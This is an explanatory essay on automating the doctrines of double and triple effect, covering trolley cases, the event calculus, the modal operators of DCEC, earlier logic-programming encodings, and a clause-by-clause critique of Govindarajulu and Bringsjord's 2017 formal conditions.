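# Automating the doctrines of double and triple effect in a modal event calculus

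## The doctrine of double effect, the trolley cases and the event calculus

The doctrine of double effect is an ethical principle about acts that have both a good effect and a bad one. According to the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm, such as a death, as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The doctrine comes from Catholic moral theology. People have since used it in arguments about self-defence, abortion, the bombing of military targets near civilians, and the care of the dying.

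*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) turns the doctrine into a list of conditions that a computer program can check by proof. The two researchers, based at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, had in mind autonomous machines such as self-driving cars, which may face choices where every option harms someone. A designer could use the conditions to build a machine that respects the doctrine, and an inspector could use them to examine someone else's machine. Both uses require a formal language that can describe events, their effects, and what an agent knows, intends and ought to do. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), where "deontic" means "concerned with duty".

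### The traditional conditions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the principle goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. The defender intends to stay alive and does not intend the attacker's death. Aquinas added that a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully, however good his intention.

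Later theologians turned this reasoning into a list. Joseph Mangan's version of 1949 has four conditions, and an act must meet all of them:

1. The act in itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means that produces the good one.
4. The agent has a reason for allowing the bad effect that is grave enough in proportion to it.

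The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* has a similar list with two refinements. It adds that an agent who could obtain the good effect without the bad one should do so. It also specifies that the third condition concerns the order of causes, which may differ from the order in time, so a harm can come before the good effect without causing it.

The second and third conditions overlap, because a person who uses a harm as a means normally intends it, but they require different evidence. Applying the second requires knowledge of the agent's mind, while the third depends on how the effects are causally related. The 2017 formalisation keeps them separate for this reason, and much of the difficulty in automating the doctrine comes from the second.

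The fourth condition, proportionality, matters more than summaries of the doctrine suggest. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she only foresees the death and does not intend it, because kidney stones don't justify causing a death. How to measure proportion is disputed. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, denies that it amounts to adding up benefits and subtracting harms. She argues that trolley cases give that impression because they involve strangers about whom we know nothing; if the one person on the side track is your eight-year-old daughter, or the five are escaped murderers, counting lives no longer settles the question. The 2017 conditions use a sum of numerical values, which is the approach she rejects.

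Writers also differ over how strict the doctrine is. In traditional Catholic use, the prohibition on intentionally killing an innocent person is absolute. A secular version can make the weaker claim that a reason that justifies causing a harm as a side effect may not justify causing it as a means.

### Intending and foreseeing

Most later discussion shares the definition of intention that the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) gave in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. In the strict sense, a person intends both the ends he aims at and the means he chooses for reaching them, even if he regrets the means. He does not strictly intend a result of his act that he foresees but wants neither as an end nor as a means. Foot borrows Jeremy Bentham's term "oblique intention" for such results; "foreseen side effect" is now the more common phrase.

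Suppose that the dose of morphine needed to relieve a dying patient's pain would also shorten the patient's life. (In practice, properly used opioids cannot be expected to hasten death, according to reviews of the medical evidence cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.) One doctor gives the dose to relieve the pain, knowing that the patient will die sooner. Another gives the same dose to bring on death and so end the suffering. The outcome is the same, but on the traditional view only the first doctor acts permissibly.

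The difference between the two doctors would show if the pain eased but the patient lived. The first would have everything she wanted, while the second would have failed and would have a reason to inject again. Foot makes the same point with a tram driver and a judge. The driver of a runaway tram steers towards one man to avoid hitting five, but if the man manages to cling to the tunnel wall, the driver does not climb down and kill him with a crowbar. A judge who frames an innocent man to pacify a mob, however, needs the man dead and must find another method if the hanging goes wrong. Certainty plays no part in the definition, so the first doctor can be as sure of the death as the second. Intentions are hard to verify from outside because the two doctors behave alike as long as everything goes to plan.

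It can be wrong to cause a harm that one foresees but does not intend. Foot recalls merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous, and imagines unemployed gravediggers who sell the same oil to create work for themselves. Only the gravediggers intend the deaths, but both groups are murderers, because earning a living does not justify causing deaths, whether they are intended or only foreseen.

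It is harder to say where an intended means stops and a side effect begins. Foot describes a party of cave explorers trapped by rising water behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit. They blast him out with dynamite, then explain that they never intended his death, only that he should be in small pieces. She expects defenders of the doctrine to reject this plea, and asks what standard of "closeness" they would use to do so. On Moschella's narrow view of intention, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to absorb the blast but not to die, even if he is almost certain to, because only absorbing the blast is part of his plan. Shelly Kagan points out that if somebody else pushed the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that this person intended the harm. Philosophers have not settled the matter. The same problem arises in a formal language. If it has one name for the blast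 hitting a body and another for the death, an agent can intend the first without intending the second, so whoever writes the description has already decided the case.

### Four trolley cases

Foot's tram case became the standard test for the doctrine after Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) replaced the driver with a passer-by and added variants. Four cases matter below.

In the switch case, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A bystander can throw a switch that sends the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one person.

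In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track beside a very heavy man. There is no switch, and only a heavy weight can stop the trolley. The bystander can push the man into its path, which will kill him and save the five.

The loop case uses the switch again, but the side track now curves round and rejoins the main track where the five are standing. One man, heavy enough to stop the trolley, stands on the side track. If he were not there, the trolley would come round the loop and kill the five anyway.

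The man-in-front case comes from an online experiment reported in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007). A heavy object on the side track will slow the trolley and give the five time to escape. A man happens to be standing in front of the object, and the trolley will kill him before it reaches the object.

Hauser and colleagues wanted a pair of cases that differ in only one respect. The switch and footbridge cases differ in several. Pushing a man involves touching him, and it uses new force to put him in danger, whereas throwing the switch redirects an existing danger. Either difference might explain why most people permit throwing the switch but not pushing the man. The experimenters therefore wrote their own version of the loop case, in which the man himself is the heavy object on the side track, and compared it with the man-in-front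 case. In both, the bystander throws the same switch, one person dies and five live. The cases differ in whether hitting the man is the means of saving the five or a side effect.

Thomson offers a test for this difference. An agent uses the one to save the five only if the agent could not have saved them had the one vanished just beforehand. In the switch case, the diverted trolley would still miss the five without the lone person, and in the man-in-front case, the heavy object would still slow the trolley without the man. The five would die without the heavy man on the footbridge or on the loop. By this test, the third traditional condition allows the switch and man-in-front cases and forbids the footbridge and loop cases.

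Thomson rejected that result because she could not believe that an extra stretch of track makes a major moral difference. She thought that the bystander may turn the trolley in the loop case as well. She concluded that the idea of using a person cannot explain our judgements, and looked to a theory of rights instead. Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect distinguishes acting in order to bring about a harm from acting because the harm will occur, and can permit turning the trolley in the loop case on that basis.

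### The event calculus

To reason about such cases, a program needs a description of what happens at each moment and what follows from it. The event calculus provides one. It is a theory in first-order logic, the standard logic of objects, their properties and relations, and the words "all" and "some". Its central notion is the *fluent*, a fact that can hold at one time and fail to hold at another, such as "P3 is dead" or "the trolley is on track 1". Five predicates do most of the work:

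| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| happens(e, t) | Event e occurs at time t. |
| initiates(e, f, t) | If e occurs at t, it starts fluent f. |
| terminates(e, f, t) | If e occurs at t, it ends fluent f. |
| Holds(f, t) | Fluent f is true at t. |
| clipped(t₁, f, t₂) | Some event between t₁ and t₂ ends f. |

A single rule connects them. If an event happens at t₁ and initiates f, and if nothing clips f between t₁ and a later time t₂, then f holds at t₂:

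```
happens(e, t₁) ∧ initiates(e, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬clipped(t₁, f, t₂)  →  Holds(f, t₂)
```

The morphine case makes a convenient trace. Let *relieved* stand for the patient's being free of pain and *failing* for the weakened breathing that will shorten the patient's life. The doctor injects at time 2, and the pain relief wears off at time 7:

```
happens(inject, 2)
initiates(inject, relieved, 2)
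initiates(inject, failing, 2)
happens(wearoff, 7)
terminates(wearoff, relieved, 7)
```

The patient is free of pain at time 5. The injection started *relieved* at time 2 and no event between 2 and 5 ends it, so ¬clipped(2, relieved, 5) is true and the rule yields Holds(relieved, 5). The drug wore off at time 7, which makes clipped(2, relieved, 9) true and blocks the rule for time 9. A companion rule for terminated fluents then yields ¬Holds(relieved, 9). No event ends *failing*, so it holds at time 9 and at every later time. Deaths in the trolley cases work the same way, since an event starts the fluent dead(P3) and no later event ends it.

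The reasoner in this trace assumes that nothing else happened between times 2 and 5, although the list of events doesn't say so. It treats the listed events and effects as the only ones there are. Without such an assumption, nobody could conclude that anything persists. The assumption also means that new information can remove a conclusion. If we add an antidote at time 4 that terminates *relieved*, Holds(relieved, 5) no longer follows. An extra premise never has this effect in ordinary logic, and logicians call reasoning that permits it *non-monotonic*. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that their notion of proof is non-monotonic because it includes the event calculus. They write Γ for the background theory, the whole set of formulae about the world and the agent, and Γ ⊢ φ for "φ is provable from Γ".

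The trace would be the same for both doctors. It contains two effects of one injection but doesn't indicate which effect the doctor wanted.

### Operators for knowledge, intention and duty

DCEC supplies what is missing by adding *modal operators*, symbols that attach to a whole formula and place it within an agent's knowledge, wishes or duties. The important ones for double effect are these:

| Operator | Meaning |
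|---|---|
| K(a, t, φ) | Agent a knows at time t that φ. |
| B(a, t, φ) | Agent a believes at t that φ. |
| D(a, t, Holds(f, t′)) | Agent a desires at t that fluent f hold at t′. |
| I(a, t, φ) | Agent a intends at t that φ. |
| O(a, t, σ, χ) | In situation σ, agent a ought at t to see to χ. |

DCEC also has operators for perception, communication and common knowledge. It is *typed*, meaning that every symbol belongs to a sort such as agent, event, moment or fluent, much as variables have types in a programming language. An action is an event made up of an agent and a type of act, so action(a, α) is the event of agent a doing α.

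These operators distinguish the two doctors, d₁ and d₂. Both know what the injection will do to the patient's breathing, so both satisfy K(d, 2, Holds(failing, 9)). The first doctor intends only the relief, I(d₁, 2, Holds(relieved, 5)), and has no intention about *failing*, while the second intends the harm itself, I(d₂, 2, Holds(failing, 9)). An agent therefore foresees a harm without intending it when the agent knows or believes that the harm will hold and there is no matching formula under I.

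The obligation operator takes both a situation and a duty. Older systems of deontic logic apply "ought" to a single proposition, which is known to produce contradictions, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord adopted the two-part form to avoid them. The duty, written χ in their grammar, states that some action happens or does not happen. A prohibition is then an obligation that the action not happen, written O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)).

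It may seem simpler to treat "knows" as one more predicate of first-order logic, alongside *happens* and *Holds*. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show what goes wrong with a small murder mystery. An investigator, a, knows that the killer is the person who owns the knife. The investigator does not know that Moe is the killer. Moe, as it happens, owns the knife. All three statements can be true together. If K is an ordinary predicate, however, they lead to a contradiction in two steps:

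```
1.  K(a, Killer(owner(knife)))      given
2.  ¬K(a, Killer(Moe))              given
3.  Moe = owner(knife)              given
4.  K(a, Killer(Moe))               from 1 and 3
5.  contradiction                   from 2 and 4
```

The argument fails at line 4. First-order logic lets one replace any name with another name for the same thing, which is harmless in "Moe is tall" or "the trolley hit Moe". But what somebody knows depends on how they think of the thing, and the investigator has not connected the knife's owner with Moe. Logicians call such contexts *intensional*, with an s, and they include belief and desire as well as intention.

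The same fault would be serious for double effect if it affected the intention operator I. Suppose a bystander sees only a dark shape on the side track and throws the switch so that the trolley will hit it, not knowing that the shape is a man. If I were an ordinary predicate, the step from line 3 to line 4 would turn his intention that the trolley hit the shape into an intention that it hit the man. He would then count as intending a harm that he did not know about.

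Many logics of belief and intention define such operators using possible worlds, so that an agent knows φ if φ is true in every world compatible with the agent's information. DCEC instead defines each operator by its inference rules.

One of these rules allows the inference from K(a, t, φ) to φ, since nobody can know what is false. Under another, an agent who knows all the formulae in a set also knows any φ provable from that set. This second rule gives the right answer in the murder mystery. Once the investigator also knows that Moe owns the knife, it follows that the investigator knows that Moe is the killer, so the second premise becomes false.

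The rule is an idealisation, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge, because real people do not know everything that follows from what they know. They think it suits organisations and other deliberate agents better. This matters for double effect because an agent who obeys the rule foresees every harm that is provable from its own knowledge, including those that a human being in a hurry would miss. A further rule idealises duty in a similar way. If an agent believes that it is in situation σ, has an obligation to see to χ in that situation, and believes that it has this obligation, this rule implies that the agent intends χ. It therefore excludes agents who accept a duty but do not intend to carry it out.

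## Double effect in logic programs, 2007 to 2016

Logic programs produced double-effect verdicts on trolley cases ten years before Govindarajulu and Bringsjord published their conditions. A logic program consists of facts and if-then rules. An interpreter derives whatever follows from them and treats anything it cannot derive as false. These programs had no operators for knowledge, intention or duty, so they had to distinguish intended harm from foreseen harm in other ways.

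### Decisions as hypotheses in ACORDA

*Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2007) encodes six trolley cases in ACORDA, a Prolog-based system that works out the consequences of possible decisions before choosing among them. Each possible decision is an *abducible*, a hypothesis that the system may assume. For each choice of hypothesis, ACORDA computes a *stable model*, a consistent set of everything that follows from the program and that hypothesis. An integrity constraint then removes every model that contains an intentional killing, and a preference rule compares the deaths in the remaining models.

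In their footbridge program, a bystander named Ian stands near a heavy man, John. Pereira and Saptawijaya also put a heavy rock within his reach, to see whether the program would pick it. With the conditions to the left of each arrow, the rules for shoving are:

```
stand_near(X)                                  →  expect(shove(X))
consider(shove(X))                             →  on_track(X)
on_track(X) ∧ heavy(X)                         →  stop_train(X)
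on_track(X) ∧ human(X)                         →  kill(1)
on_track(X) ∧ inanimate_object(X)              →  kill(0)
stop_train(X) ∧ inanimate_object(X) ∧ kill(N)  →  end(save_men, ni_kill(N))
stop_train(X) ∧ human(X) ∧ kill(N)             →  end(save_men, i_kill(N))
```

The label `i_kill` marks an intentional killing and `ni_kill` a non-intentional one. Two more rules turn the first label into a prohibition, where `falsum` is a statement that no acceptable model may contain:

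```
end(save_men, i_kill(N))  →  intentional_killing
intentional_killing       →  falsum
```

Ian can watch, shove John, or shove the rock. If he only watches, five people die. If he shoves John, John is on the track and stops the trolley, one person dies, and the last rule in the longer list yields `i_kill(1)`. That leads to `falsum`, which eliminates the model. Shoving the rock yields `ni_kill(0)`, which the constraint allows. The preference rule then compares five deaths with none and discards watching, so only shoving the rock remains. When only John is nearby, only the model in which Ian watches satisfies the constraint, so he must let the five die.

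The other programs follow the same plan. Two of the six cases are new here. In the drop-man case, a switch drops a heavy man from a footbridge into the trolley's path. In the collapse-bridge case, the switch brings down the footbridge, which stops the trolley, and a man who happens to be standing on the bridge dies. The last column of the table gives the majority judgements that the legal scholar John Mikhail reported on the act that kills the one person.

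| Case | Options left by the constraint | Option preferred | People's judgement of the killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | throw the switch, watch | throw the switch | permissible |
| Footbridge, with a rock also nearby | shove the rock, watch | shove the rock | impermissible |
| Loop, with a rock on a second loop | divert towards the rock, watch | divert towards the rock | impermissible |
| Man-in-front | throw the switch, watch | throw the switch | permissible |
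| Drop man | watch | watch | impermissible |
| Collapse bridge | throw the switch, watch | throw the switch | permissible |

The program agrees with the majority in every case. This is weak evidence for the encoding, because Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote the rules to reproduce the majority's judgements.

Pereira and Saptawijaya also had to change their preference rule for one footbridge variant. In this variant, either John or the rock is near Ian, but not both, and a single program covers the two possibilities. The ordinary rule would compare models across them. It would discard watching beside John because shoving the rock kills nobody, even though there is no rock to shove in that situation. They replaced it with a rule that discards watching only when the rock is there.

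### Where the label comes from

The footbridge program does not infer what Ian intends. Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote the rule that ends in `i_kill`, and the constraint only checks for that label.

The rule is not arbitrary, however. The same pair of labelling rules, with small changes of wording, appears in the programs for five of the six cases. They classify a killing as intentional when a human being stops or slows the trolley. This is a reasonable approximation of the traditional condition that the harm must not be the means, but it can give the wrong result. Suppose the lone man in the switch case is heavy enough to slow the trolley. The diverted trolley would miss the five anyway, so his death is still a side effect, but the rules would label it intentional. The actual switch program avoids this problem because it includes only the non-intentional label.

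The man-in-front program depends on a similar choice. It lists the rock as on the side track and the man only as in front of the rock, although he is on the side track too. If a modeller listed him as a heavy object on the side track, the program would forbid throwing the switch.

### A causal account in answer set programming

In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) objected mainly that the ACORDA programs do no moral reasoning about an outcome, because they receive its moral character as a label. They also objected that each new case requires a new program, and that the rules state the link between an act and its results without any account of causation.

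Their alternative describes the world without ethics, then adds ethics as a separate layer. They wrote the description in a simplified event calculus, using answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which each stable model is a solution to the problem. Time advances in whole steps. Besides actions, the calculus has *automatic events*, which occur without the agent whenever their preconditions hold. The trolley's run from one section of track to the next and a crash are both automatic events. A crash takes priority over a run, so a trolley that hits somebody stops. The same set of facts covers both the switch and footbridge cases. Five people are on section 4 of the main track, one is on section 3 of the side track, and an onlooker is on the bridge.

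Two causal relations connect this description to the ethical layer. An event has as consequences the fluents it starts, the events that those fluents make possible and that do occur, and so on down the chain. Prevention is more complicated, since it concerns something that did not happen. One event prevents another if three things are true:

- It ends a fluent on which the other event depends, directly or through a chain.
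- The other event's remaining preconditions are in place.
- The other event never occurs.

An event counts as undesirable if it ends a fluent that represents a right, such as being alive. The rule that matters most for the trolley cases then reads:

```
Occurs(A, T) ∧ Consequence(A, E₁) ∧ Prevents(E₁, E₂)
   ∧ Undesirable(E₁) ∧ Undesirable(E₂)  →  Impermissible(A, T)
```

Under this rule, an act is impermissible if it leads to a harm that prevents another harm. Three other rules cover the remaining ways a bad effect can be a means to a good one.

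When the agent pushes the onlooker at time 0, the onlooker lands on section 2 of the main track, where the trolley hits him at time 2 and stops. Otherwise it would have continued to section 4, so the solver derives that the crash with the onlooker prevents the crash with the five. Both crashes are undesirable, so the rule makes the push impermissible. Throwing the switch takes the trolley off the main track at time 0, and the solver derives that the switch itself prevents the crash with the five. The man on the side track dies at time 4, but his death prevents nothing, so throwing the switch is permissible.

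The programmers did not specify which killing was the means, which is a real advance on ACORDA, but the description still needs careful tuning. In the published trace for the switch case, the trolley also runs forward along the main track at time 0, so it is on both tracks at time 1. The solver then drops the main-track branch because another event overtakes it.

Berreby and colleagues merged the traditional conditions on intention and on means because they held that using an event as a means amounts to intending it. They acknowledged that the two conditions are no longer equivalent once a model represents intentions explicitly, which theirs does not.

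Their proportionality condition is limited. It considers only the number of lives, as Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) pointed out in *Embedded ethics*. It also compares events one pair at a time. An act that caused three separate accidents, each killing one person, and one event that saved two people would pass, because each comparison would be one death against two lives saved.

### A counterfactual test for means

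In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* (2016), Pereira and Saptawijaya replaced the hand-written label with a counterfactual test. The test applies when an agent acts to achieve a goal G and the act also causes a harm E. If G would have failed without E, then E was a means to G and the act is impermissible. Otherwise E was a side effect. They conceded that the earlier kind of integrity constraint works only when the modeller writes a detailed enough description.

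They answer the question in three steps adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, leaving out his probabilities. Their main example is a pair of bombing raids that kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber kills civilians in order to frighten the enemy into ending the war. The tactical bomber destroys a military target, which ends the war, and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Written as causal chains, the two programs are:

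```
Terror:    bomb → civilian target hit → civilians killed → enemy terrorised → war ends

Tactical:  bomb → military target hit → war ends
           bomb → civilians killed
```

The first step, abduction, finds hypotheses that explain what happened. In each program, only the bombing explains both the civilian deaths and the end of the war. The second step, intervention, makes "civilians killed" false by blocking the rule that would produce it, and leaves everything else unchanged. The third step derives the consequences again. In the terror program, the enemy is no longer terrorised and the war goes on, so the deaths were a means. In the tactical program, the war still ends, so they were a side effect. In the loop case, the test forbids diverting the trolley because the only rule that leads to the rescue depends on the man being hit.

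The test covers only one condition of the doctrine and does not weigh the deaths against the benefit. It also fails when something else would have achieved the goal anyway. Pereira and Saptawijaya show how this can happen with the example of a forest fire. If there were both a storm and a barbecue, there would have been a fire even without lightning, because the barbecue would have started one. Similarly, if the terror-bombing program included a naval blockade that would have ended the war anyway, the war would still end without the civilian deaths. The test would therefore classify the deaths as a side effect, although the bomber killed those people to frighten the enemy.

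Berreby and colleagues had rejected counterfactual definitions of causation for this reason. In their example, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands by, ready to throw his own if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, but she still broke it. Their method follows the chain of events that occurred, so a backup cause doesn't change its result.

Even after the counterfactual test was introduced, Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016) still used the older method, ACORDA's constraints and preferences, for the trolley cases in *Modeling morality using logic programming*.

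### Two formal treatments without programs

Mikhail's *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011) gives a psychological account in which people judge moral cases by unconscious principles, much as they judge sentences by a grammar they cannot state. His model contains a set of prohibitions and permissions, including double effect, and a format for describing acts, circumstances and intentions. It also has conversion rules for turning the story a person hears into such a description. The logic programs have no such rules, since the modeller reads the story and writes the facts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider Mikhail's treatment careful but not formal enough to automate.

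In *The Principle of Double Effect Applied to Ethical Dilemmas of Social Robots* (2016), Martin Mose Bentzen of the Technical University of Denmark gave the doctrine a formal semantics, which specifies when a formula is true in a model. His models contain actions, causes and utilities, as well as the agent's intentions, which the logic programs omit. An act is permitted exactly when a certain formula is true. Bentzen applied the semantics to a dilemma from the roboticist Alan Winfield's work, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that it had no implementation.

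### Do trolley verdicts need modal operators?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord count both logic-programming projects among the first formal models of double effect that can run on a computer. They object that both systems are *extensional*, meaning that names for the same thing are always interchangeable. Such systems, they argue, quickly produce contradictions about knowledge and intention, as in the murder mystery about Moe and the knife. They add that the doctrine requires quantification over utilities, and that simple propositions, like those in the bombing examples, are not expressive enough to model it.

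The warning about contradictions does not apply to the programs as written. The faulty substitution cannot occur in them because none has a predicate that, like "knows", takes a whole statement as its object. ACORDA's `i_kill` takes a number, and the predicates of Berreby and colleagues take events, fluents and times. Logic programs of this sort also normally treat different names as names of different things, so they could not include the premise that Moe is the owner of the knife.

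The objection about quantities is also weak for the trolley cases. ACORDA and the 2015 program both use variables for numbers of people, and the only arithmetic these cases require is comparing two such numbers.

The programs may leave out something the doctrine needs. One test is to compare pairs of acts that the doctrine judges differently and check whether their causal facts also differ. If they do, a program can distinguish the acts without representing anyone's mental states.

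| Permitted act | Forbidden act | Do the causal facts differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing the switch | Pushing the man off the footbridge | Yes |
| Diverting the trolley in the man-in-front case | Diverting it in the loop case | Yes |
| Collapsing the bridge | Dropping the man | Yes |
| Injecting morphine to relieve pain | Injecting the same dose to bring on death | No |
| Throwing the switch to save the five | Throwing it to kill an enemy on the side track | No |

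The two cases in each of the three standard trolley pairs differ in their causal facts. In the forbidden act the man's body stops or slows the trolley, while in the permitted act something else saves the five. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's 2017 simulations of the switch and footbridge cases are consistent with this, since the two cases differed only in the condition that the harm must not be a means, and the intention operator did not separate them. They class their means operator (▷) as modal, but its definition refers to fluents, times and what is provable, not to anyone's knowledge or wishes.

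This works because a trolley story states, or lets us assume, that the agent wants to save the five. With that aim fixed, the causal structure shows which harms are part of the plan. In each of the last two rows of the table, the two acts have different aims but the same causal facts. ACORDA, the 2015 program and the counterfactual test would each receive identical input for the two acts, and so would have to give them the same verdict.

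The verdict on the loop case could also depend on intention, but only for someone who accepts the doctrine of triple effect. ACORDA has a variant for that doctrine, which checks whether the agent put the man on the track, while Berreby and colleagues postponed it until they could express intentions.

A modeller could also add the missing fact without a modal operator, by writing `intends(doctor, failing)` as an ordinary fact, where *failing* is the fluent for the patient's weakened breathing. A further rule would forbid any act whose agent intends a harmful fluent. This would distinguish the two doctors and the two bystanders at the switch, and it would cause no contradiction as long as each thing has a single name. It would not be enough for the bystander who mistakes the man on the side track for a dark shape. The modeller would also need separate rules to derive an agent's intentions from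 the duties the agent accepts and to represent what one agent believes about another's intentions. The standard trolley cases require none of this, since each has a single agent who knows who is on the tracks and what will happen to them.

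## The 2017 conditions for double effect, clause by clause

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state the doctrine twice, in English as clauses C1 to C5 and in DCEC as formulae F1 to F4. Both versions assume a ranking of acts (forbidden, neutral, obligatory), which is typical of duty-based ethics. They also assume a numerical value for each effect, which is typical of consequentialism. An act complies with double effect if and only if it meets every clause:

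- **C1.** The act is not forbidden. It must rank as neutral or higher.
- **C2.** The net utility of the act is greater than some positive amount γ.
- **C3a.** The agent intends only the good effects.
- **C3b.** The agent intends none of the bad effects.
- **C4.** The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- **C5.** If there are bad effects, the agent would prefer a different situation in which the act was unnecessary.

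C1 to C4 cover the same ground as Mangan's four traditional conditions, with proportionality moved up to second place and the condition on intention split in two. C5 is an addition, and the 2017 paper gives no formula for it. The formal version therefore consists of the other clauses, with F3 standing for F3a and F3b together:

```
DDE(Γ, σ, a, α, t, H)  ⇔  F1 ∧ F2 ∧ F3 ∧ F4
```

The left-hand side means that, given the background theory Γ, agent a complies with double effect by doing α at time t in situation σ, counting effects up to the horizon H.

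An act's effects are the fluents it initiates, α_I, and the fluents it terminates, α_T. The utility function μ assigns a real number to each fluent at each time. A fluent is good if its utility is positive, bad if it is negative, and neutral if it is zero. Neutral fluents play no part in the conditions. An act can therefore do good by starting a good fluent or ending a bad one, and do harm by starting a bad fluent or ending a good one. The morphine injection starts one good fluent, *relieved*, and one bad fluent, *failing*. A drug that restored the patient's breathing would do good by ending *failing*. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord take μ as given, but note that a machine might have to learn it, which could be very hard.

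The formulae below follow the paper's preprint. The English wording of the clauses is the same in the version Govindarajulu and Bringsjord published at IJCAI, a large AI conference. The formula and the wording disagree in three places, so anyone who implements the conditions has to choose between them.

### F1: the act is not forbidden

The preprint gives F1 as:

```
Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))
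```

The symbol ⊬ means "does not prove". The part that begins with O is the prohibition on α, and the ¬ in front negates it. F1 therefore requires that Γ *not* prove that α is free of prohibition. The sentence introducing the formula requires the opposite, that α is not prohibited.

F1 as printed appears to contain an extra negation. If Γ is consistent and proves that an act is forbidden, it cannot also prove that the act is not forbidden, so the act satisfies F1. Any act that Γ proves to be permissible fails F1.

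Either of two changes would repair F1. Deleting the inner negation would make it require that Γ not prove a prohibition. Keeping the negation and replacing ⊬ with ⊢ would make it require that Γ prove there is no prohibition.

| What Γ proves about α | F1 as printed | Γ ⊬ O(… ¬happens …) | Γ ⊢ ¬O(… ¬happens …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is forbidden | passes | fails | fails |
| It is not forbidden | fails | passes | passes |
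| Neither | passes | passes | fails |

The repairs differ only when Γ proves neither that an action is forbidden nor that it is permitted, but for a real machine that would be the usual case. The rules given to a self-driving car will not cover most of the manoeuvres it could make. If the negation is deleted, a manoeuvre the rules don't cover passes F1 and is then tested against the other clauses. If F1 instead requires a proof of permission, the car may make a harmful manoeuvre only if someone has explicitly permitted it.

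The paper offers some support for the stricter repair. It lists what a system must expose before anyone can check it for double effect, and the item on prohibitions has the form ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ), which the stricter F1 would have to prove. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) has a later list that puts the first negation in brackets, so the item covers both prohibitions and permissions and would serve either repair.

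The trolley simulations would not have exposed the misprint. The parts of Γ that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe include a duty to save the people on the main track, but no rule about whether one may throw switches or push people. If Γ has no such rule, F1 gives the same result with or without the printed negation.

Whichever repair a modeller chooses, F1 depends on which prohibitions Γ contains. If Γ forbids all killing, and throwing the switch counts as killing the man on the side track, then throwing the switch fails F1 regardless of how its good and bad effects compare. Mangan's first condition avoids this because it requires only that the act *in itself* be good or indifferent, and leaves its effects to the other conditions. F1 has no such restriction, so the modeller has to keep prohibitions based on harmful effects out of Γ.

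Taken literally, the definitions in the 2021 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues are circular. The paper imagines an AI system that decides whether a gun will fire. One of the system's rules forbids preventing another person from achieving their goals, unless double effect overrides the prohibition. In one simulation, the system allows a shot that kills a gunman and saves four police officers, because it can prove that the shot complies with double effect. But C1, which the paper repeats, requires that the shot not be forbidden, so whether the shot complies depends on whether it is forbidden, and whether it is forbidden depends on whether it complies. The definitions are consistent with the shot complying and not being forbidden, but also with it being forbidden and not complying. The circularity disappears if C1 covers only prohibitions on the act apart from its effects.

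### F2: net benefit

F2 turns proportionality into a sum:

```
Γ ⊢  Σ_{y = t+1 … H} [ Σ_{f ∈ α_I} μ(f, y)  −  Σ_{f ∈ α_T} μ(f, y) ]  >  γ
```

For each time after the act, up to the horizon, the formula adds the utilities of the fluents the act starts and subtracts the utilities of those it ends. Ending a bad fluent counts as a benefit because subtracting its negative utility raises the total. The total over all times must exceed the threshold γ.

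In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's trolley simulations, μ is −1 for dead(P) at every time and 0 for every other fluent, and γ is 0.5. The trolley threatens two people, P1 and P2, instead of the usual five, and the agent might sacrifice a third, P3.

With these values, no rescue satisfies F2 read literally. No fluent has positive utility, so the sum can be positive only if the act ends someone's state of being dead, which means bringing them back to life. Throwing the switch saves P1 and P2, but neither has died, so it ends no such state. The fluents it directly starts and ends concern which track the trolley is on, and their utility is zero. If dead(P3) counts as a further effect, the sum becomes negative. Adding a fluent alive(P) with positive utility would not help, since P1 and P2 were alive before anyone touched the switch.

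The formula also does not check whether a fluent holds at the time it is counted. It would count pain relief as an effect of the morphine injection at time 9, although the drug wore off at time 7. It would count P3's death against the bystander from the first step after the switch, before the trolley has reached P3.

Comparing two histories, one with the act and one without it, repairs both faults:

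```
Γ ⊢  Σ_{y = t+1 … H} [ V(y, with α)  −  V(y, without α) ]  >  γ
```

Here V(y, …) is the sum of μ(f, y) over the fluents that hold at time y in that history. Preventing a death now counts as a benefit, because the death holds only in the history without the act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord probably computed something similar, since they simulated each scenario with and without the act and mention that the simulation helps to compute F2.

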